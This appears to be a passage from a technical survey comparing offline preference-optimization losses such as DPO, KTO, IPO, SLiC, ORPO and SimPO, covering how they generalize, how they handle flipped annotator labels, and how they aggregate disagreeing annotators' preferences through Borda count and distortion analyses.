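On familiar requests, models trained with the three offline losses score within six points of each other, but on DataAdvisor, DPO scores 47 points higher than ORPO. No model refused more than about 2% of harmless requests at the temperature used for this comparison, so DPO's advantage didn't come from refusing everything. This is some of the clearest evidence from comparisons of offline losses that models can behave similarly on prompts near the training data but apply different preferences on prompts further from it.

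The comparison doesn't establish that the losses caused the difference. KTO and DPO had the same learning rate, but KTO's β was 0.5 and DPO's was 0.1. At 0.5, KTO's loss curve flattens after a fifth as much change in log-probability as it would at 0.1, so the KTO model may have stayed closer to the SFT model, which answered 91% of the DataAdvisor requests. A small change could be enough for requests like those in training but not for unfamiliar ones. Too little training is a less likely explanation for ORPO's poor result, because its learning rate was eight times DPO's. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO's SFT term caused it.

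The two studies used safety preferences from the same collection but got opposite results for KTO. It beat DPO on OLMo without SFT but clearly lost to DPO on LLaMA-7B. ORPO was the least safe offline loss on both models, though it beat KTO on Llama-3.1-8B after SFT on cybercrime data.

Janiak and colleagues also found that the methods differed in a milder preference, answer length. Their general training data favored long answers, and models trained with DPO and KTO were often less concise than the SFT model. ORPO models stayed closest to the SFT model, and PPO models tended to be more concise. Longer answers made DPO models better at offering safe alternatives when they refused a request, but also added padding to ordinary answers.

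The preference for longer responses did not carry over to every task. On Reddit summaries, which made up very little of the training data, DPO scored 5 points higher for conciseness than on familiar prompts and KTO scored 11 points higher, but ORPO scored 11 points lower. A preference that a loss strengthens on one kind of prompt can evidently be weak or absent on another. On factual accuracy, which mainly measures competence, the methods mostly differed little in how well they generalized.

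The results also conflict on the diversity of answers. Using a measure based on sentence similarity, Janiak and colleagues found that ORPO was the only method that did not make answers more alike than the SFT model's. Karouzos and colleagues found that ORPO reduced diversity, and by more than KTO did.

### How implicit rewards generalize

Another way to separate a model's preferences from its writing ability is to have it score answers that someone else wrote. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this with DPO's implicit reward in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They compared it with an explicit reward model, the kind that RLHF uses, which adds a small scoring layer to a language model. They trained both on the same comparisons and measured how often each gave the higher score to the response that annotators preferred.

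On held-out pairs from the training dataset, DPO's implicit reward model and the explicit reward model did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments. DPO trailed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most.

Different annotators labeled some of the test datasets, so part of either model's errors may reflect disagreement between annotators instead of poor generalization. To reduce this problem, Lin and colleagues also trained both models on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested them on news summaries labeled by the same annotators. DPO's implicit reward again did worse.

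The difference affected the finished chatbot when developers used the scores to label new training data. After two more rounds of DPO on newly generated answers, a small Gemma model trained with the explicit model's labels had a length-corrected win rate of 13.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 11.1% when trained with labels from the implicit reward.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback. The explicit model usually did better when they paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, but the implicit model did as well or better when they switched to mathematics or programming. These results show that an earlier survey by Xiao and colleagues was too broad in concluding that DPO is simpler to train but generalizes less well.

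They trace the weakness to the specific words in the training responses. In the simplest case, answers are one word long and the network is frozen except for its last layer, which stores a vector for each word. A word's log-probability is the dot product of its vector with the network's representation of the prompt, minus a normalizing term that is the same for all words. That term cancels in the margin between two words' log-probabilities, so a training pair changes only the vectors for its two words.

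If a model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the relative probability of "Absolutely" and "Never" does not change on any prompt, however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward fits the training pairs perfectly but does no better than guessing on unseen words. An explicit reward model can also fit the pairs perfectly, but it scores the internal representation of the whole answer, so it can generalize to "Absolutely" if the network represents it much like "Yes".

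With longer answers, the implicit reward can be less accurate than guessing. Razin and colleagues trained four small models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. On new statements with the original answer wording, the implicit reward was always right. When the researchers reworded the answers but kept their meaning, it was right only 2% of the time, while the explicit reward model was right every time.

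A score of 2% means that the model almost always ranked reworded disagreement above reworded agreement. Training on an agreeing answer makes its exact next word more likely and plausible alternatives less likely, including words that a paraphrase would use. For rejected answers, it does the reverse. The model can therefore learn to prefer particular sentences and learn the opposite preference for their paraphrases.

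If a user asked about the statement, the model would probably answer in one of the phrasings it had learned rather than argue against it. Similarly, a model may be unable to write a response that has a high implicit reward. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. On new graphs, it picked the valid route over an invalid one 99.3% of the time but never produced a valid route.

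The study changed how the model computes a reward but kept the data and the loss function the same. It shows that models that agree perfectly on the training pairs can have opposite preferences elsewhere, but it doesn't rank DPO against its variants. The argument about one-word answers applies equally to IPO and the newer form of SLiC, because they also train only the difference between two log-probabilities.

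An SFT term, like the one in ORPO, would change the result because it lowers the probability of every word except the chosen one, and lowers the more probable words most. This could change whether "Absolutely" or "Never" is more probable, but because of their initial probabilities, not their meanings. Testing DPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO on reworded answers about contested topics would show whether any of them teaches a stance rather than just the sentences that expressed it.

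## Wrong labels

People who label thousands of comparisons sometimes pick the answer they like less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the share of reversed labels at 5% to 20% in most datasets, while *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates above 25% for HH-RLHF. If the methods' loss functions respond differently to these errors, two models trained on the same dataset with different methods could end up with different values.

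### Random flips

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers answer A, and each label has a probability e of coming out reversed. The dataset then records A as the winner in a share

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

of the comparisons. Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). As long as e is below one half, A keeps its majority, but the majority shrinks. At e = 0.2, a 90% majority becomes 74% and a 60% majority becomes 56%. *ROPO* (2024) proves the same shift for the preference probabilities at DPO's optimum.

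The optimal margins for DPO and IPO shrink accordingly. With p = 1, e = 0.2 and β = τ = 1, DPO's margin falls from unbounded to log 4, or 1.39, and IPO's falls from 0.5 to 0.3. When the majority is not unanimous, SLiC's margin stays at 1/β and KTO's stays unbounded, because both margins depend only on which side has the majority.

When a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, IPO's margin shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e on every question, so multiplying τ by the same factor restores the original margins. No value of β does this for DPO, because its margins shrink unevenly. At e = 0.2, DPO's margin on a 90–10 question falls from 5.4 to 4.3 times its margin on a 60–40 question. IPO's ratio stays at 4, so random flips bring the two losses' targets closer together.

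A smaller margin can still change what the model writes. Suppose the reference policy writes A 20% of the time and 90% of annotators prefer A. With β = 1 and correct labels, the optimal policy under DPO writes A 69% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, it writes A 42% of the time, although its implicit reward is still higher for A.

### The push from one mislabeled pair

A model may learn from many pairs that A is better, then train on a similar pair whose label wrongly favors B. The margin h, measured in the direction of the label, is then negative. The table gives each loss's push toward the label as a multiple of its push at the start of training, with τ = β for IPO. KTO scores responses separately, so for KTO the first column is β(s(y) − z_0) on the chosen response.

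| βh | DPO | IPO | SLiC | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.96 | 9 | 1 | 0.07 |
| −2 | 1.76 | 5 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −7 | 0 | 0.07 |

DPO's push on a mislabeled pair never exceeds twice its starting strength. But its push on correctly labeled pairs fades as the model learns them, so when the model favors the better response by a margin of 2 in every pair, one mislabeled pair has more influence than seven correct ones. IPO's push grows without limit as the model moves away from the label. Its fixed target limits this movement by keeping margins small, but a single pair whose label the model strongly contradicts can have more influence under IPO than under any of the other methods.

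KTO's updates shrink equally whether the model strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with a label, so wrong pairs never gain weight relative to correct ones. This helps when the model is right and the label is wrong. But if the model learns a mistaken preference early in training, KTO also gives little weight to the correct labels that contradict it.

### Corrections and what they assume

Three corrections for wrong labels are simple changes to DPO. Let ℓ(h) = −log σ(βh) be the loss on the recorded label, so ℓ(−h) is the loss on the reversed label, and let ε be the flip rate the developer assumes.

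cDPO: (1 − ε)·ℓ(h) + ε·ℓ(−h)

rDPO: [(1 − ε)·ℓ(h) − ε·ℓ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

Dr. DPO: −β′·log E[exp(−ℓ(h)/β′)]

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a form of label smoothing that treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε. On a single pair, it stops widening the margin once σ(βh) reaches 1 − ε, which prevents extreme margins, but it does not undo label flips. If 20% of the labels are already flipped and ε is 0.2, cDPO in effect applies the flips a second time. From those labels, DPO would learn a unanimous preference as 80%, and cDPO would learn it as 68%.

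*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives robust DPO (rDPO), a loss that removes the effect of flipped labels on average. Suppose A is truly better than B and h is its margin over B. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the loss's numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h). With probability ε the label is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − ε)ℓ(−h) − εℓ(h). When the two cases are averaged by probability, the ℓ(−h) terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2ε)ℓ(h). Dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2ε, gives the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels.

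The drawback of rDPO is that it pushes harder than DPO on every pair, including the mislabeled ones. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's weight σ(−βh), while cDPO subtracts ε. At ε = 0.2, rDPO adds a third, and this addition stays constant however wide the margin becomes. If the network treats similar prompts alike, the updates from right and wrong labels balance at the correct preference, but if it memorizes each label, the loss keeps falling without limit. By their theory, rDPO also needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, or about 2.8 times as much at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

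Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same construction works for IPO and SLiC. For IPO, the corrected loss simplifies to the original loss with its target margin divided by 1 − 2ε. Correcting IPO for random flips is therefore the same as lowering its β, so a developer who tunes β may make this correction without thinking about noise.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposed Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO", which gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate but must choose β′, which sets how sharply the weights fall as the fit worsens. The default is 1, and the best value was lower when there were more flips.

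At Dr. DPO's default setting, β′ = 1, a pair's weight is proportional to σ(βh), so its push is proportional to σ(βh)·σ(−βh). This is KTO's curve applied to the margin, and the target is also KTO's. Minimizing the loss means maximizing the average of σ(βh), and with a 60% majority that average keeps rising as the margin grows. The method therefore treats a 40% minority as noise, and at the optimum the model always gives the majority's answer. At β′ = 2 the optimal margin is finite but still twice DPO's. A developer who adopts this correction to deal with careless annotators also changes how firmly the model takes sides on contested questions.

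More recent methods try to correct individual pairs. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's own margin to estimate how likely a label is to be right, reversed or uninformative, and mixes three losses in those proportions. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. Most pairs keep a weight of exactly 1, and a weight below one half reverses the direction of training for that pair. Both methods work without a flip rate but need a model that is already right about most pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that with only one label per pair, no estimator can reliably detect every flip unless the true margins are large.

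### Experiments with flipped labels

Im and Li ran the experiment closest to a test of values. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC on Anthropic's persona datasets, which pair statements with the answers a model with a certain attitude would give. One attitude was a desire to remove safety precautions, and another was a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals with agents the model can't communicate with. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels and measured how often the trained model's implicit reward favored the right answer on new statements, averaged over ten runs.

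Accuracy fell in much the same way under all three losses. The choice of loss mattered less than how far apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were before training. The acausal-trade statements were over three times as far apart as those about safety precautions, and accuracy on them held up at higher flip rates. The instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both sets better and was more robust, while a 3B model separated them less and did worst. This supports the view that the data and the starting model matter more than the loss, at least among these three losses and over two epochs.

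Other experiments compare the losses by the quality of the trained model. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue movie reviews positively, flipped 40% of the labels, and scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons with three random seeds, and gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They then used a reward model to compare each trained model with one trained by DPO on correct labels.

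| Experiment | Flips | Measure | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, step 400 | 40% | sentiment, 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 | n/a |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, step 1,000 | 40% | sentiment, 0 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 | n/a |
| Wu and colleagues | 30% | reward accuracy | 58.5% | 58.7% | 61.5% | n/a | 60.6% | 62.7% |
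| Wu and colleagues | 40% | win rate | 49.0% | 45.7% | n/a | n/a | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | 10% | win rate | 45.9% | 43.9% | n/a | n/a | 49.4% | n/a |
| Luo and colleagues | 30% | win rate | 34.5% | 29.9% | n/a | n/a | 40.0% | n/a |

The most consistent result is that cDPO does not help. Its win rates are lower than DPO's in both studies that report them, which is expected if cDPO applies the flips twice. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a similar gap on a planning dataset with 30% flips, where cDPO scored 70.6% and DPO 79.6%, although cDPO was trained on graded labels and DPO on binary ones. rDPO beats DPO in every row.

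The order of DPO, IPO and SLiC is less stable. In the movie-review experiment, DPO was last at step 400 but had overtaken IPO and cDPO by step 1,000. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, IPO had higher reward accuracy than DPO but scored lower on MT-Bench with 40% of labels flipped. Training time also mattered in Luo and colleagues' results. The methods without pair-by-pair corrections all scored between 29.3% and 30.4% after one epoch, and the differences between them emerged only in the second.

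Dr. DPO's results are harder to trust. Its win rate in the HH-RLHF experiment was 56.7% with the original labels and 61.7% after Wu and colleagues reversed 40% of them, and it is unclear why bad labels would improve a model. Cho and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Dr. DPO's win rate against DPO trained on correct labels fell from 51.3% with 5% of labels flipped to 33.8% with 30% flipped. Over the same range, the win rate of ROPO, which discards pairs that look mislabeled, rose from 55.6% to 56.9%, and PLC-DPO's fell from 66.9% to 61.9%. These figures come from single runs on 80 questions, with a standard error of over five points.

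In the same test, a baseline called rDPO came last with 20% and 30% of labels flipped, which seems to contradict the good results for rDPO. Cho and colleagues credit this baseline to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues list a Park paper from that year among methods against length exploitation, so the baseline may be a different method with nearly the same name.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the pair-by-pair corrections fell on flipped pairs. Their own method and PLC-DPO both kept a win rate of about 54% as the flip rate rose, so both beat DPO trained on correct labels. With 30% flips, 51% of their method's correction landed on flipped pairs, compared with 30% for PLC-DPO, which is what chance would give. If PLC-DPO can match the best win rate without finding the wrong labels, its advantage probably comes from something else, such as smaller margins overall.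 Both methods beat DPO even with no added flips. The question isn't settled, because Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO's estimates did identify flips better than chance.

There is little evidence on the remaining losses. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct trained with SimPO averaged 24.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard when 10% of the labels were flipped, and 23.1 when 20% were. KTO has the strongest theoretical claim to robustness, but none of these flip experiments includes it. Cho and colleagues trained a paired version of KTO for their main comparison but left it out of their main flip test.

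### Errors that lean one way

Annotators' mistakes are often not random. A long answer can look thorough to someone who doesn't read it closely, and an answer that agrees with the user can seem helpful. Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer the shorter of two answers on reflection, but 40% of that group mark the longer one because it looks more complete, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. The shorter answer then wins only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the recorded comparisons, so the dataset favors the longer one. If the same share of labels (28%) were flipped at random, the shorter answer would still win 59%.

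The next table gives the share of shorter answers at each loss's optimum, with β = τ = 1 and a reference policy that writes both answers equally often. cDPO and rDPO assume a flip rate of 28%, and Dr. DPO uses β′ = 1.

| Loss | Correct labels | 28% random flips | 28% flips toward length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70% | 59% | 42% |
| IPO | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| SLiC | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| KTO | 100% | 100% | 0% |
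| cDPO | 59% | 54% | 46% |
| rDPO | 95% | 70% | 32% |
| Dr. DPO | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Every loss favors the longer answer. With random flips, rDPO recovers the true 70% exactly. With biased flips, it makes the error worse than DPO does, because it treats the recorded majority as smaller than the true one. Random flips don't change the targets of KTO and Dr. DPO, but with biased flips both methods adopt the error completely. IPO's optimum looks best only because it barely favors either answer in any column.

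A simulation by Luo and colleagues shows the same limit. They fitted linear models to comparisons with known true preferences and measured the angle between the true preference direction and the learned one. When label flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the average angle was 34 degrees for both DPO and rDPO, 32 for their own method, and 9 for a model fitted to the correct labels. rDPO did bring the overall size of the weights closer to the true size, so its correction changed the strength of the learned preferences but not their direction.

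*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) reports that noise-corrected DPO losses were of limited use for language models when both the SFT examples and the comparisons contained systematic errors. It suggests that errors a model learns during SFT are hard to remove afterward with preference optimization.

Corrections based on the model's own margins can backfire here. Once a model has learned to favor longer answers, its margins conflict with the 42% of labels that favor the shorter answer, so a method that looks for such conflicts will discount or reverse the correct labels. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their margins may mislead when the policy and the reference policy share systematic errors. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) similarly argues that fitting an attacker's labels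 makes the opposing correct labels look difficult, and that Dr. DPO then gives them less weight.

A correction can reverse a systematic error only if it allows the flip probability to differ between pairs and to exceed one half. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes such a loss, which gives no weight to a pair with an estimated flip probability of 50% and trains toward the rejected answer when the probability is higher. The estimate has to come from something other than the biased labels, such as a careful second reading of a few hundred pairs. A developer can also design the loss to counter one known bias. For example, SimPO's division by length works against a preference for long answers, but not against a preference for agreeable ones.

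Raheja and Pochhi say that all these methods share the problem of exploiting length, which fits the table. For a developer worried about biased annotators, changing the labels is likely to achieve more than changing the loss, as it did when Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 votes against refusals. But someone has to decide which labels are wrong, and they can't tell from the comparisons alone whether annotators chose the longer answer by mistake or because they liked it.

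## Annotators who disagree

Suppose 70% of the labels on two answers to a question about immigration favor answer A. Perhaps every annotator prefers A, and 30% of them clicked the wrong button. Or perhaps 70% of annotators favor open borders, 30% oppose them, and nobody made a mistake. The dataset is the same in both cases, so an offline preference loss will produce the same model.

A correction for wrong labels assumes that disagreement comes from labeling errors. Suppose 70% of annotators choose answer A and 30% choose B. If a developer sets rDPO's rate of flipped labels to 30%, the correction treats the preference for A as unanimous, and the optimal model never gives B, even though 30% of annotators may have sincerely preferred it.

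Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity, carelessness, or the instructions the annotator received. They prove that when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, independently, the pooled labels still rank the responses by their average value to annotators.

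Groups with different values usually disagree much more about some responses than others. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. The wealthier users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on user feedback removes the information, because comparisons record which answer a user prefers but not how much it matters to them. This helps most users slightly and hurts the others a lot.

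### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that an annotator prefers a response to an alternative drawn from the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO.

The proof is short. Write r(y) for DPO's implicit reward, β·s(y). Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives, for every response y,

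average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′).

The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward.

IPO produces the same ranking more directly. Its objective, from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, is the policy's average Borda count minus the KL penalty, so the optimal margin between two responses is the difference in their Borda counts divided by τ. DPO and IPO therefore rank responses in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favor the better one. As in the two-answer example, their margins nearly match on questions that divide annotators evenly if τ is a quarter of β.

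These results assume unlimited comparisons for each prompt and a model that can represent any distribution. They also assume that the two responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution, which isn't true of a dataset that always pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The order applies to implicit rewards, but how likely the model is to write a response also depends on the starting model, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes.

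Ranking by Borda count can conflict with majority opinion. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, while B beats C by 90% to 10%. If each response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, A has a Borda count of 57% and B has 60%, so DPO and IPO put B first although most annotators prefer A to B. Tang and colleagues conjectured that some of the guarantee of siding with the majority would carry over to models that give each response its own score, but it does not in this example.

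*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining people's preferences. A developer who chooses DPO to save compute also chooses a voting rule, with its known weaknesses. Under Borda count, for instance, annotators can gain by lying. If B is A's main rival, someone who wants A to win can lower B's score by marking it as worse than C, even if they prefer B to C.

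### A rare response that changes the order of two others

Shirali and colleagues show that the order can depend on which responses the developer sampled. In their example, two equal-sized groups of annotators compare three responses, and each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that group's own rewards.

| Response | Reward, group A | Reward, group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
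| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward and narrowly beats response 1, winning 50.2% of their comparisons. But response 1 wins 57.5% of its comparisons with response 3, while response 2 wins only 52.0%. Group B likes response 2 far more than response 3, but its members already choose response 2 almost every time, so the extra strength of their preference adds almost nothing to its win rate.

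If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and responses 1 and 2 are equally common, the Borda counts of responses 1 and 2 are 50.05% and 50.14%, so DPO and IPO favor response 2. If response 3 makes up 4%, the counts are 50.20% and 50.18%, and both losses favor response 1. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not restore the original order.

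The differences are tiny, so their effect on the model depends on β. Suppose the reference policy gives all three responses the same probability. With β = 0.1, response 2's share of the combined probability of responses 1 and 2 at DPO's optimum falls only from 51% to just under 50%. With β = 0.003, which worked best for DPO on Llama 8B in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the share falls from 79% to 45%.

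Careless annotators can also change the order. When a developer samples the three responses equally often, response 1 comes first, but if annotators become so careless that each gap in reward affects their choices half as much, response 2 comes first, even though the rewards are the same.

### A compromise that nobody strongly wants

In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium-length ones.

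| Summary | Group that likes long | Group that likes short | Group that likes medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. A medium summary beats a short one 73% of the time with two of the groups and 5% of the time with the group that likes short summaries, for an average of 50.3%. It does equally well against a long summary. The Borda counts are 50.2% for medium summaries and 49.9% for the others. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* puts it, Borda count favors "breadth of acceptability" over depth of support.

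The same thing could happen with political questions. If one group of annotators wants an argument for open borders, another wants an argument against them, and a third slightly prefers a hedged answer, the model may learn to hedge.

Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but a compromise can be reasonable. Medium summaries give every group a reward of 1. An even mix of short and long summaries gives two groups an average reward of 2 and the third group 0. The mix has the higher average reward overall, but a developer who cares most about the worst-off group would choose medium summaries.

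### KTO, SLiC and SimPO on the same labels

The loss formulas show what each loss would do with these summary preferences. The table gives the share of medium summaries at each loss's optimum if the reference policy writes all three lengths equally often. Here, IPO's τ equals β, and KTO has equal weights and a fixed reference point.

| Objective | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 26% | 2% | 0% |
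| DPO | 34% | 36% | 97% |
| IPO | 33% | 34% | 59% |
| SLiC | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| KTO | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When β is small, a 50.3% win rate is enough for a model trained with DPO to write medium summaries almost all the time. IPO would have the same effect if τ were a quarter of β.

SLiC widens the margin to 1/β however small the majority is. It also doesn't always rank responses by Borda count. In the example with three numbered responses, SLiC's optimum gives responses 1 and 2 the same score whether response 3 makes up 2% or 4% of the samples. It also gives A and B the same score in the example where A beats B by 60% to 40%. Different pairwise losses can therefore lead to different orderings of responses as well as different strengths of preference, at least when training runs to completion.

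If a developer splits each comparison into a desirable and an undesirable example for KTO, a response is labeled desirable as often as it wins. KTO therefore makes responses with a Borda count above 50% more likely and those below 50% less likely. Only medium summaries are above 50%, so the optimal model under KTO writes only medium summaries.

SimPO scores a summary by its average log-probability per token. If its margin γ were zero, this score would rank summaries exactly as Borda count does. The proof doesn't hold for a positive γ, although SimPO still gives medium summaries the highest score in this example. But the trained model may write short summaries more often, because a text with fewer tokens can have a higher total probability despite a slightly lower average.

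Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's pull toward the majority's answer as an advantage, and argue that KTO implicitly ignores noisy and intransitive data. But a minority's contradictory labels can reflect different values instead of noise, and intransitive data can come from sincere disagreement. If three equal groups rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every answer has a Borda count of 50%, so DPO, IPO and KTO don't learn to favor any of them, even though every annotator has firm preferences.

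*Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) argues instead that KTO has the same optimum as DPO and RLHF when its weights are equal and the data are balanced. The proof relies on similarities between DPO's model of preferences and KTO's model of value. But in the two-answer example, DPO's optimal margin is finite and KTO's is not, so the claim doesn't seem to hold for KTO's original loss when annotators disagree.

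### How often real opinions produce these cases

To find out whether such reversals occur in practice, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center. For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The respondents were 45% Republican or Republican-leaning, 48% Democratic or Democratic-leaning, and 7% neither.

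The researchers estimated each group's reward for each option from how often its members chose it. When all options were equally likely to appear in comparisons, the third option had the highest Borda count, although every group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving 20% of the sampling probability between options changed which one had the highest Borda count.

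The researchers chose that question as an illustration, so their count across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys is more informative. Some change in sampling altered the Borda ranking for 306 of those questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability was enough.

This suggests that sampling matters for a sizable minority of contested questions. However, Pew's respondents chose from a list rather than comparing pairs of written answers. The calculation also assumes everyone in a political group has the same rewards, and the researchers did not train a model on the results.

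The problem could grow over repeated rounds of training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyzes IPO in the case where a deployed model influences its own later training, and finds that this feedback can reinforce the effects of the original sample.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much average utility users can lose because training relies on comparisons. Each user assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(k·[u(x) − u(y)]), where k measures how reliably users choose what they like. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

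If users choose a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, k is about 4.6. With one comparison per user, no method can then guarantee a distortion below 2.34, even with unlimited users. Without a KL constraint, DPO and RLHF pick the response with the highest Borda count. Their distortion is higher than 2.34 but at most 2.34², or about 5.5. IPO does the same in this setting, so these bounds also apply to it.

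A limit on KL divergence can make things much worse. To illustrate the argument that Gölz and colleagues use, suppose 95% of users give response A a utility of 0.22, B a utility of 0 and C a utility of 1. The other 5% give B a utility of 1 and both A and C a utility of 0. If C accounts for 98% of the sampled responses, A and B are compared almost only with C. A beats C 5.1% of the time, while B beats C 5.9% of the time because the minority chooses B so reliably. B therefore has a higher Borda count than A.

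If the reference policy almost never writes C, a strict KL limit leaves only A and B as options, and DPO selects B even though B's average utility is 0.05 and A's is 0.21. Gölz and colleagues prove that such losses of utility can grow exponentially with k. If the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, the losses have no upper bound.

They leave the distortion of other methods as an open question. But this argument depends only on B scoring higher than A, which is also true under IPO, so switching from DPO to IPO probably wouldn't help. Using comparisons that resemble the reference policy's own answers might help, since the example depends on a large mismatch between the comparisons and those answers.

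Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee of 2.34, with or without a KL limit and however the developer samples the pairs. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons. Developers usually run it online, by having the model compete against itself, so they can't adopt it just by changing an offline loss. These are worst-case results, and an ordinary dataset may be far from the worst case.

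### Preference collapse

A model can rank responses correctly and still leave out the minority's view. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that maximizing reward without regularization produces only the majority's answer, which it calls preference collapse. It proposes "preference matching", in which the model gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. For example, if the prediction is that 60% of people would choose an answer favoring open borders, the model gives that answer 60% of the time.

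The standard KL penalty achieves this if β is 1 and the reference policy gives every answer the same probability. At the much smaller β that developers usually choose, the trained policy mostly gives the majority's answer.

The paper requires matching only for prompts with no single correct answer, but a DPO run normally uses one β for every prompt. A developer who sets β to 1 to preserve disagreement about immigration may also teach the model to repeat a factual error as often as annotators made it. To treat the two cases differently, the developer needs to know which disagreements come from values and which from mistakes.

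### Why anonymous comparisons are not enough

No loss can always recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations, each containing two equal groups that give response A a value of 0. The groups value response B at 3 and −1 in the first population, for an average of 1, and at 1 and −3 in the second, for an average of −1. In both populations, one group always prefers B and the other always prefers A, so the comparisons split 50–50. Any algorithm that ranks A and B from these comparisons must therefore rank them wrongly for at least one population.

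Real annotators are less consistent, and Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to any smooth relationship between reward and choice. They multiply everyone's rewards by a large number such as 100, then add enough indifferent annotators to make up 99% of the population. The average reward stays the same, but 99% of the labels are coin flips. As the multiplier grows, the comparisons get closer to pure noise, whatever the original rewards were.

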